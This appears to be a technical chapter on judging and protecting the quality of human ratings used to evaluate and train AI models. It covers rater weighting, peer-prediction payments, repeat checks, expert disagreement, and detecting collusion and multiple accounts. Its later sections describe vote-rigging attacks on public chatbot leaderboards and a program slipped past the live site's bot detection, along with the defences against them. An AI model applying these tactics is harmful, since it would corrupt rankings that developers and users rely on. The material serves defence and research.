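The pharmacist's vote weighs 2.20 and each impostor's weighs 0.41. If she chooses one answer and both impostors choose the other, she wins by 2.20 to 0.81, and her answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. A majority vote would have chosen the impostors' answer. Over many questions, majority voting would be right 79 percent of the time and weighted voting 90 percent. It would take six such impostors, making mistakes independently, to outvote her.

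The method has to estimate these accuracies from the raters' answers. The pharmacist agrees with the majority on 82 percent of questions and each impostor does on 76 percent, so the three look similar at first. With very many questions, her answer outweighs the two impostors' combined by the sixth round, and the estimates slowly approach 0.9 for her and 0.6 for each of them. When Dawid and Skene proposed the procedure, nobody knew under what conditions it would find the right values. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs for simplified versions.

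The full model needs a lot of data because, on a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 error rates for every rater. A specialist who has judged only 30 answers hasn't provided nearly enough data to do that. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes estimating error rates for each rater but keeping them close to a common pattern. The full model also treats every question as equally hard. An extension called GLAD estimates difficulty too, so that a rater assigned mostly hard questions doesn't look incompetent.

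### When the majority coordinates

The model's most important assumption is that raters' mistakes are independent once the right answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Collusion breaks this assumption. For example, three impostors who agree on their answers in advance and are right 60 percent of the time can outvote two specialists who are each right 90 percent of the time.

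Because the impostors form the majority on every question, they appear to be right 100 percent of the time in the first round, while each specialist agrees with them only 58 percent of the time. In the next round the method gives the impostors all the weight and produces the same estimates, so it stops. The company ends up with answers that are right 60 percent of the time and a report that its two specialists are barely better than chance. Three laypeople who had no contact with each other but all favoured the more confident answer would have a similar effect.

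The specialists agree with each other on 82 percent of questions. If two raters really were each right 58 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on only 51 percent. Looking for such discrepancies is one way to find a coordinated group.

A more direct remedy is to add some answers from outside the group. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, with starting estimates based on 400 human labels. In the example above, each impostor would get about 12 of 20 gold questions right, and each specialist about 18. If the company based the weights on those scores alone, the specialists' answer would win whenever they agreed, and the final answers would be right 92 percent of the time instead of 60. The company should then keep the weights fixed, because further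 rounds on the ordinary questions could shift the estimates back in the impostors' favour.

### Paying raters for predicting one another

Statistical methods work with whatever answers raters give. Peer prediction tries to get better answers by basing each rater's pay on what the others say. Simply paying raters to agree doesn't work, because a specialist who suspects that most raters will miss a subtle mistake would earn more by pretending to miss it too.

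Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better rule in 2005. A rater reports only an answer. The company works out what that answer implies about the probability of each answer from a randomly chosen peer, and pays the rater more if it gave a high probability to what the peer actually said. In one version, the payment is

$$a + b\,\ln P(\text{peer's answer} \mid \text{rater's answer})$$

with constants *a* and *b* chosen by the company. The logarithm has the useful property that, on average, people score best when the probabilities match what they really believe. An honest answer produces those probabilities, as long as the peer is honest too and the company knows how raters' opinions are related.

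*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule of this kind on MTurk with a story about Halloween. Children visit a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20 percent of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70 percent are. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child by comparing their claim with another child's.

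| Child's claim | Other child claims M&M's | Other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A child who gets M&M's should think type B is more likely, which puts the chance that another child also got M&M's at 59 percent. If the others are honest, this child earns $0.92 on average by telling the truth and $0.67 by lying. For a child who gets gummy bears, the chance that another child got M&M's is 34 percent, and the average payments are $0.90 for honesty and $0.57 for lying. Honesty is an equilibrium because no child gains by lying when the others are honest.

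However, it is not the only one. If every child claims M&M's regardless of what they received, each earns $1.50, and a child who honestly claims gummy bears instead gets $0.30. The clown pays the most for claims that contain no information. Similarly, raters who all chose the first answer without reading either could earn more than raters who did the work.

Players found this out quickly. Groups of three played 20 rounds, seeing a summary of one another's past claims but communicating in no other way. By the end, all three players were claiming M&M's in about 46 percent of the games and had settled on honesty in only about 5 percent. Gao and colleagues then tried rules for groups of four that removed the reward for making identical claims. This stopped most of the coordination, but players did not settle on honesty in any game. When players instead received a flat $0.90 per round, two-thirds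 were honest throughout.

The flat payment had an advantage in this experiment because players could find the truth without effort. Raters have to read two long answers before they have an honest opinion, and a flat payment gives them no reason to make the effort. Players also stayed with the same partners for all 20 rounds, which a platform could prevent by assigning peers at random. Still, the experiment refutes the hope that people will naturally choose the honest equilibrium.

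### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the company to know how raters' opinions are related. Each rater answers the question and also predicts what percentage of the other raters will give each answer. A rater who chose answer *k* gets the score

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

where *x*ⱼ is the share of raters who chose answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is this rater's prediction of that share, and *ȳ*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The constant *α* sets how much accurate predictions count. The logarithm before the sum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of raters choose an answer and the average prediction was 20 percent, everyone who chose it gains 0.41, although they are in the minority.

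Honest answers earn higher expected scores because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the Halloween story, children with M&M's expect 59 percent of the others to have them, and know that children with gummy bears expect only 34 percent. The average prediction will therefore fall between the two, so children with M&M's expect their own answer to be more common than predicted. In a very large group of honest players, a child with M&M's expects a score of 0.12 for telling the truth and −0.29 for lying. A child with gummy bears expects 0.08 for telling the truth and −0.37 for lying.

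The proof assumes a large group whose members share the same beliefs before they form their own opinions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, notes that real respondents often start with very different beliefs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that honesty loses its advantage if everybody already knows how common each opinion is, because their own opinion then adds nothing. It adds that honesty can also lose its advantage when people give the same answer for different reasons.

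Raters can also still coordinate. If they all choose the first answer and predict that everyone will, each scores zero. With *α* = 1 the scores always add up to zero, so honest raters also average zero, even though they have to read the answers.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the Bayesian truth serum stops people from claiming knowledge they lack, which is close to the problem of impostors. In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of these items. They told some participants that the third with the highest truth-serum scores would win $25, while in the control group the same prize went to a random third. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when participants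 earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

These participants had also heard that honest answers would score higher and that an MIT professor had invented the method. The 2024 review argues that most such experiments measure the effect of telling people that honesty is rewarded, and that telling them this would work without any formula. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid them more for certain results. Promising that honesty would be rewarded reduced lying, but, as the review points out, showing people their scores added little. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments provides better evidence for the formula. Participants received scores without an explanation and gradually stopped claiming to recognise invented items. Raters who work on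 a platform for months would have time to learn in the same way. They might also learn that the promise is false, because honesty maximises the reward only if the other raters are honest and the method's assumptions hold.

### Making lazy coordination unprofitable

Later rules compare raters across several tasks. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains a 2013 design by Dasgupta and Ghosh for questions with two options. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a task they share, and loses a point if their answer to a second task matches the peer's answer to a third. If two raters both always choose the first option, their answers always match, so each gains one point and loses one, for a net score of zero.

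The average payment is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Two specialists who are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of shared tasks and match on 50 percent of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.32 points per task. An impostor who is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.08 when paired with a specialist. The rule therefore rewards expertise as well as effort when most peers are specialists. Under most other peer-prediction rules too, an impostor who honestly reports an opinion of little value can still earn some of the reward.

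Shnayder and colleagues extend the design to questions with more than two answers by rewarding any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance, so a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale might count as agreement. They prove that no other strategy earns more than honesty, and that answering without looking at the question earns less. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) presents a rule under which honesty gives the highest expected payment whatever the other raters do.

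These guarantees depend on how raters think and how the company pays them. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier proofs assume raters care only about their average score, which isn't true if the company pays a bonus above a threshold. The paper proposes a rule for two-option questions that works for a much wider range of payments. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers raters whose impressions vary in strength. These raters have to decide how strong an impression must be to count as "yes", and several well-known rules no longer guarantee honest answers.

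Raters may also all rely on a feature that has nothing to do with quality. If two raters always prefer the longer answer, they agree on every shared task and on half the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 points, more than the two specialists. Companies can defeat this rule by pairing answers of equal length, but they can't anticipate every such feature. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check a random fraction of answers against known ones, which again requires gold questions for at least part of the work.

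### Asking the same rater twice

A company can also repeat a question later and see whether the rater makes the same choice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this with checking raters' choices against an expert's. When people are evenly divided about which response is better, a careful rater will often disagree with the expert for good reasons but should still agree with their own earlier choice. Repeating questions then detects carelessness better than checking against an expert does, provided that careful raters seldom change their minds.

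Raters don't always agree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had compared pairs of chatbot answers repeated some of their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If every choice were between two options, people with a stable preference who chose their preferred answer 80 percent of the time and the other answer 20 percent of the time would be expected to be this consistent. Choices marked "slightly better" were especially unreliable, so the project tested its models only on the "much better" ones.

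Such changes needn't be the rater's fault. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. There is little to have an opinion about in an exchange of greetings, but a thoughtful person could see the neutral reply as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

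Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If each rating costs $0.50, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough only if the company chooses them well. If it required 14 of the 20 answers to match, it would catch 94 percent of people who guess between two options, but it would also fail 47 percent of raters who are as consistent as the ten people above. Repeating pairs with a clear difference in quality would reduce these false rejections.

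Consistency doesn't measure whether a rater is right. An impostor who always prefers the more confident answer will make the same choice every time, and a pharmacist may rightly change her mind after looking something up between sessions.

### Three psychiatrists

The methods described so far treat disagreement mainly as a sign of mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined how much specialists disagree. Three certified psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches to therapy each rated the same 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The replies came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. They rated the replies on eight five-point scales, after spending 90 minutes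 practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. By common conventions, an ICC under 0.40 is poor, and an alpha under 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. Every scale fell below both thresholds, including the four shown in the table.

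| Scale | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies to people with ADHD. Their disagreements followed a pattern. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 96 percent of those that Expert A gave a 4.

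Interviews afterwards showed why. Expert C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, Expert A looked first for anything that might hurt the user, Expert B asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C focused particularly on culture and social circumstances.

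Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. If one psychiatrist always gives a point less than another, their ratings differ, but they would choose the same winner when comparing two replies. Asking raters for comparisons would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but not on the boundaries scale, where Expert C gave nearly every reply the same rating. The company could settle that disagreement itself by deciding when its chatbot must mention that it is an AI and telling the raters.

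Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession. Each rated every reply only once, so the study can't tell disagreement between the psychiatrists from one psychiatrist's changes of mind. They explained their ratings in interviews afterward, and those explanations may be tidier than the thinking behind the ratings. But the pattern in the ratings on boundaries is so regular that carelessness is unlikely to explain it. A platform that removed the rater who agreed least with the others would probably have removed a qualified psychiatrist for applying a clear and defensible rule.

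### What filtering removes

Filtering raters can change the results considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of requests:

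$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same size}}$$

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. In simulations with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts and using only the less consistent half changed 11. It isn't clear whether the 18.6 percent covers only the 17 changes or both groups. Replacing the raters in a panel of five would change some verdicts anyway, so a useful comparison would be the number that change after removing half the raters at random.

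The case for filtering is that random answers hide what people think. Suppose 80 percent of attentive raters prefer one answer, and 40 percent of raters guess. Overall support then falls to 68 percent, and the chance that a panel of five chooses the preferred answer falls from 94 to 81 percent. PluriHarms contains ratings that are hard to defend. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

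Filtering raters may remove people who simply disagree with the majority. This risk is obvious when a company removes raters for low agreement, because each removal makes the remaining group more uniform and the next dissenter easier to notice. Filtering by consistency seems safer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, sex, income and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so at least in this dataset, the filter did not indirectly exclude a demographic group.

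It did exclude people with more permissive opinions, however, and the inconsistency score may have been partly responsible. The score measures how much a person's ratings vary across *different* requests on one theme, and such variation can be reasonable. Someone who rates three requests about self-injury 90, 90 and 90 will tend to look consistent, while someone who gives 90, 50 and 10, because one of the requests came from a person trying to avoid the risks, will tend to look inconsistent. A filter based on this score could therefore favour raters who react to the topic over raters who read the request. Measuring consistency by repeating the same request would avoid the problem.

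A company can collect evidence on whether raters in a minority are guessing or have a real opinion. Raters with a real opinion should give the same answers when asked again and agree with one another more often than chance would predict, while guessers won't. Impostors who share a misconception will also show this pattern, so the company also needs gold questions from the same field.

| Raters who disagree with the majority | Repeat their own answers | Agree with one another | Pass hard gold questions |
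|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Seldom | No more than chance | Seldom |
| Impostors with a shared misconception | Usually | Yes | Seldom |
| Specialists with a minority view | Usually | Yes | Usually |

A lone specialist with an unusual approach, such as Expert C, would have nobody to agree with. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before they start rating. The company could then check whether that approach predicts their ratings. A match would be much harder to fake than an explanation given afterwards. The company could also ask experts to predict how others will rate, as in the truth serum, since a specialist who knows the field will often know that most colleagues disagree.

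None of this shows whether filtering produces a better model, and Ghafouri and colleagues say its effect on reward models remains an open question. Researchers could test it by training one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then having new raters judge the results. The new raters would include some who share the views of people the filter removed. Until someone runs that experiment, a company is safer keeping the ratings it distrusts in a separate file than deleting them.

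## Detecting collusion and multiple accounts

Comparing raters works only if they answer independently, and they can fail to do so in at least four ways. One rater may copy another's answers, perhaps changing a few to hide it. A group may agree in advance what to answer. Raters may work separately but share what they know about the checks, including which questions are gold. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) examines this weakness. Finally, one operator may run many accounts (a Sybil attack), so that the company counts a single opinion several times. The evidence includes answers that match too closely and traces that accounts share, such as a device or a bank account.

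| What is happening | Answers | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| One rater copies another | Match closely, including the mistakes | The copier usually answers later and faster |
| A group agrees on answers | Match on the agreed questions | Often none on the platform |
| Raters share knowledge of the checks | Better on gold questions than on ordinary ones | Often none on the platform |
| One operator runs many accounts | Match closely, unless the operator varies them | Shared devices, payment details or working hours |

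Comparing raters' answers may miss people who share only their knowledge of the gold questions, because they answer the ordinary questions independently. To find them, a specialist has to judge some of their ordinary answers. If the gold questions are no easier than the rest, someone who gets 95 percent of them right should get about 47 of 50 ordinary ones right. A score of 35 would be very hard to explain by luck.

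### Answers that match too well

Suppose two raters each choose the right one of two answers 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

If two raters working independently have a 68% chance of agreeing on each question, they should agree on about 68 of 100 shared questions, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.68 \times 0.32} \approx 4.7$. Agreement on 95 is almost six standard deviations higher. An independent pair would agree that often only about once in 29 billion tries.

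A large platform, however, has to compare many pairs of raters. Among 10,000 raters there are about 50 million pairs. If the company flagged every pair more than three standard deviations above the expected agreement, it would flag about 62,000 innocent pairs. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the risk the company will tolerate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of flagging any innocent pair to at most 5 percent, the company can allow each innocent pair only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flagged. In this example, that raises the threshold from 82 matches out of 100 to 94.

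Such a strict threshold misses colluders who have few questions in common. Even two raters who agreed every time would need 54 shared questions to reach it. The company can relax the threshold if it has a reason to test fewer pairs. If it tested only the 200 pairs that share a payment account, for example, 84 matches out of 100 would be enough.

The expected agreement also depends on how accurate the two raters are, which a company can estimate from gold questions. For raters with accuracies *p* and *q*, it is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Two specialists who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of questions, so a company that expected 68 percent from everybody would flag its best raters. Differences in difficulty raise agreement further. If all raters get the same half of the questions right and are right 60 percent of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still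 80 percent, but independent raters agree on 76 percent of questions instead of 68 percent. A safer baseline is how often other raters of similar accuracy agreed on the same questions.

### Why shared mistakes say more

Suppose one rater copies every answer from another, who is right 80 percent of the time on questions with two options. The two will share a right answer on 80 percent of questions and a wrong one on 20 percent. Two independent raters of the same accuracy would share a right answer on 64 percent and a wrong one on 4 percent. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1.25, while a shared mistake multiplies them by 5, so one shared mistake is as strong evidence of copying as about seven shared right answers. If each question had four options and the wrong ones were equally tempting, a shared mistake would multiply the odds by 15.

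When two accounts make the same mistake, it is stronger evidence that they are colluding or belong to the same person if few other raters make it. A shared mistake on a question that 95 percent of raters get right multiplies the odds by 20, compared with less than 2 on a misleading question that 60 percent get wrong.

Raters can share even rare mistakes without colluding. Two pharmacists who learned from the same outdated textbook will repeat its errors, and so will raters who followed the same faulty instructions. Relying on the same chatbot has a similar effect. Suppose two strangers each accept a chatbot's answer on nine questions out of ten and use their own judgment on the rest. If the chatbot and both raters are each right 80 percent of the time, the strangers will agree on about 94 questions out of 100, which meets even the strict threshold. Two raters whose answers match probably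 drew on a common source, but they may not have copied each other. Before accusing anybody, the company should check whether the raters' mistakes also match those of the chatbot or of other people who had the same training.

### A detector tested on admitted colluders

Researchers rarely know who colluded. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, had an unusual set of product ratings from a large e-commerce company, because 36 of the 123 raters later admitted to colluding. The colluders belonged to about six groups of 2 to 11 people. "Non-adversarial" means they wanted to save effort and didn't care about the result. Typically, one member of a group did the rating and the others handed in slightly altered copies.

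The detector first subtracts each product's average rating, since two people who both like a popular product have told the company little about each other. It then compares what is left. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are two raters' departures from the average on product *i*, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

which is 1 when the departures follow exactly the same pattern and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose three products average 6, 5 and 7. Someone who rates them 9, 3 and 8 departs by 3, −2 and 1. A copier who changes the ratings to 8, 3 and 9 departs by 2, −2 and 2, and the similarity is 0.93. The detector flags pairs above 0.85.

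On the real ratings, the method caught 94.7 percent of colluders (its recall), and 85.7 percent of the people it flagged had colluded (its precision). These percentages correspond to 36 colluders caught, two missed and six other people flagged. That makes 38 colluders, two more than the number of admissions reported in the paper. Some of the six may have colluded without admitting it.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues then counted each group as a single rater with the group's average opinion. Before this correction, the colluders had unintentionally shifted the products' average ratings by a median of 5.3 percent and a maximum of 17.9 percent. The correction reduced these figures to 0.7 and 2.9 percent.

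Precision would be much lower on most platforms, because colluders would be rarer than in this group, where they made up nearly a third of the raters. If 1 percent of 10,000 raters colluded, a detector with the same error rates would catch 95 of the 100 colluders and flag about 700 innocent people. Having more raters would probably raise the error rate too, since each person would have more chances to resemble someone else. Detection improves with more ratings per person. In simulations with 60 raters, accuracy and precision reached 99 percent once everyone had rated at least 25 products.

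The method suits matters of opinion, though it can mistake two people with very similar tastes for colluders. On questions with a right answer, it may flag people for answering correctly. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, by Song, Liu and Zhang, describes a later detector for labelling tasks, which usually have a right answer.

### Devices, payments and working hours

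An operator who gives different answers on each account can defeat these comparisons, but still has to log in and collect the money. Platforms can therefore link accounts that share a device, a bank account or a network address. A link is stronger evidence when fewer unrelated people would share the same thing. A bank account normally belongs to one person or a couple, but a whole family may use one laptop, and a university or thousands of mobile phones may share a network address. Device links are especially useful against brokers who rent accounts, because each rented account comes with its own genuine passport and can pass an identity check.

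Working hours can reveal an operator who uses several accounts one at a time, because those accounts are never active together. Suppose two strangers each work one of three evening shifts, chosen at random each day, for 30 days. The chance that their shifts never coincide is (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000. A complete lack of overlap is therefore strong evidence against a pair the company already suspects. But a search through all 50 million pairs would turn up about 260 innocent pairs by chance, plus others who never overlap because they live on opposite sides of the world.

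Combining clues works better than relying on one. Suppose 1,000 of the 50 million pairs collude, so the odds for any pair are 1 to 50,000. If a shared bank account is 10,000 times as common among colluding pairs, finding one raises the odds to 1 to 5. If the pair's answers also match in a way that is 50 times as common among colluding pairs, the odds become 10 to 1. This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent. A married couple may share a bank account, a laptop and a medical school, all linked to their marriage, and the company would overestimate the odds of collusion if it treated these as three independent clues.

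Links can also form chains, as when one account shares a device with a second, which shares a bank account with a third. Following these chains catches operators who change one detail at a time, but a single computer in an internet café could make 200 strangers look like one operator. A company can avoid most such mistakes by ignoring traces that many accounts share and requiring at least two kinds of link.

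### Paying people not to collude

A different approach tries to make collusion unprofitable. In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) consider workers who report the quality of their own work as high or low to a company that doesn't check it. Workers may lie about their quality, and a good worker may secretly pass tasks to a cheaper, less able one.

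In the version with two workers, the company announces in advance how many tasks *n* and how large a bonus *t* each will get, depending on whether both, one or neither claims high quality. A worker who claims quality *x* earns

$$n x + t$$

The company chooses the six numbers to maximise its own expected gain under three conditions: workers must not end up worse off on average by taking part, must not gain by lying about their quality, and must not gain by colluding. The condition on lying has to cover good workers too, because the company may have to pay weak workers so much to keep them honest that good workers would gain by claiming to be weak.

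The scheme worked in simulations, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that workers are rational, that each is either good or bad and can't change the quality of their work, and that the company knows how common good workers are and how much effort the work takes them. The company would have to know, for example, how much effort a cardiologist in Nairobi puts into reading two long answers. The scheme also doesn't deal with impostors who sincerely believe that their work is good. Even without these assumptions, it is useful to know that hiring more workers can leave the company worse off, because it creates more opportunities to collude and so raises the cost of preventing collusion.

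### Votes on public leaderboards

Companies that hire raters know whom they pay, but Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) ranks AI models by votes from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. A high rank is valuable advertising, so a developer might be tempted to cheat. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* named Sybil attacks as a particular concern.

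Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's ranking. Both used copies of about 1.7 million past votes and did not alter the live ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears.

| Change in rank | False votes | Comparisons viewed |
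|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most comparisons don't include the model an attacker wants to promote, so the attacker has to go through many to find ones that do. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that votes between other models also affect the promoted model's score, since the Bradley–Terry model calculates all the scores together. They found that hundreds of false votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 false votes, attackers who exploited this effect raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for those who voted only on comparisons that included it.

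Honest rankings can be almost as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2026) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change which model comes first. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and found that many models could gain two or three places if under 2 percent of the votes were false. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were the easiest to move. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, so larger leaderboards are safer.

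### Defences for open voting

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to an attacker's costs. If the attack takes *N* actions and each account may perform *m* of them, the total is

$$\lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{preparation}}$$

where each *c* is a price and the first factor is the number of accounts, rounded up. Without any defences, one account would do and the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Suppose the site instead required a login and allowed 100 comparisons per account. The 45,000 comparisons in the first row of the table would then take 450 accounts, or $2,250 if an account cost $5. Rejecting repeated questions would be more effective, because the researchers estimate that each new question would cost the attacker about $2.20, or $99,000 in all. A login can also deter honest people who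 would rather vote anonymously, which may change whose opinions the ranking reflects.

The site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe such a test. For each vote, it calculates roughly what share *p* of earlier voters on the same pair of models gave a rating at least as high, on a scale that runs from one model winning to the other winning. After *j* votes it adds up

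$$M_j = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

and compares the total with what chance would produce. Someone who sides ten times with a model that only 10 percent of voters preferred reaches 46, when the threshold after ten votes is 35. The test looks at the total at five randomly chosen moments, so that voters can't prepare for it, and uses a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated looks.

The researchers tried the test on 25 users they had picked out by hand for asking repetitive or meaningless questions, and on 25 normal users. It flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, for a precision of 93 percent. It missed 12 users, mostly people who misbehaved some of the time, so its recall was only 52 percent. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for answers about scientific literature, adopted the same test.

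Deliberate attackers are harder to catch than careless visitors. Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed 80 percent of the gain from the crudest attack. A statistical test of voting patterns caught several other attacks, but its detection rate fell to 20 percent when a simulated attacker voted normally part of the time. The third defence discarded any vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on existing scores, was below 30 percent. The most effective attacks still raised a model six or seven places in the ranking, down from nine or ten. This filter also discards honest votes for unexpected winners, so a model's recent improvement would be hard to detect.

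Huang, Nasr and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own test, which missed attackers who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made the imitation easier to spot but also made the leaderboard worse. They acknowledge that no defence would stop someone who could afford to hire many real people. Checks for automated voting also have limits. Zhao, Rush and Goyal report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that in October 2024 they got a program past the live site's bot detection and submitted a vote.

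Arena has since tightened its rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it strengthened its limit on how often a common question counts, which removes about 10 percent of votes, and its filter against questions meant to reveal which model is answering, which removes under 4 percent. In September 2025 it started discarding votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, and rankings barely changed. Since the video leaderboards moved from the chat service Discord to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote a request can vote on the results. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but a few hundred false votes would be a large share of that total.

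None of these filters would reliably catch people who vote honestly on a biased choice of questions. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding questions in a language a model handles well could raise its rank by up to 15 places, even though every vote was sincere. They suggest grouping questions by type and giving each group a fixed weight. Developers can also distort the ranking by entering many similar models. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from this tactic from 15 places to eight, but left the average gain at just under three.

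### Making collusion harder

Companies that assign work to paid raters can do more to prevent collusion than an open website can. If raters choose their own tasks, 20 friends can all choose the same ones. If the company instead gives each question to three raters picked at random from 10,000, two or more of the friends will be assigned the same question only about once in 88,000 questions. Random assignment does much less against widespread collusion. If 30 percent of raters belonged to one group, that group would hold the majority on 22 percent of questions.

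Specialist work has the same difficulty even when collusion is rare. If only ten raters are qualified in a field, three of them collude, and each question goes to three raters chosen at random, colluders will form a majority on about 18 percent of questions. The company can recruit more specialists, or send some of the questions to a second group that has no contact with the first.

Limiting how many questions two raters share makes copying less useful, but it also removes evidence of it. If two raters each answer 1,000 questions chosen at random from 100,000, they will share about ten, far fewer than the 54 needed for the strict test. The company can fix this by giving every rater the same 60 ordinary questions, scattered through their work at different times.

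The platform should also vary, from rater to rater, which answer appears on the left. A rater who copies "left" from a colleague will then often choose the opposite answer. Two independent raters should pick the same side about half the time, however accurate they are, and so should two people with the same training or the same chatbot. A pair that picks the same side on 95 of 100 questions has almost certainly copied, unless both habitually favour one side, which their separate records would show. Colluders can get round this by describing the better answer to each other, but that is more work than sharing a list of lefts and rights.

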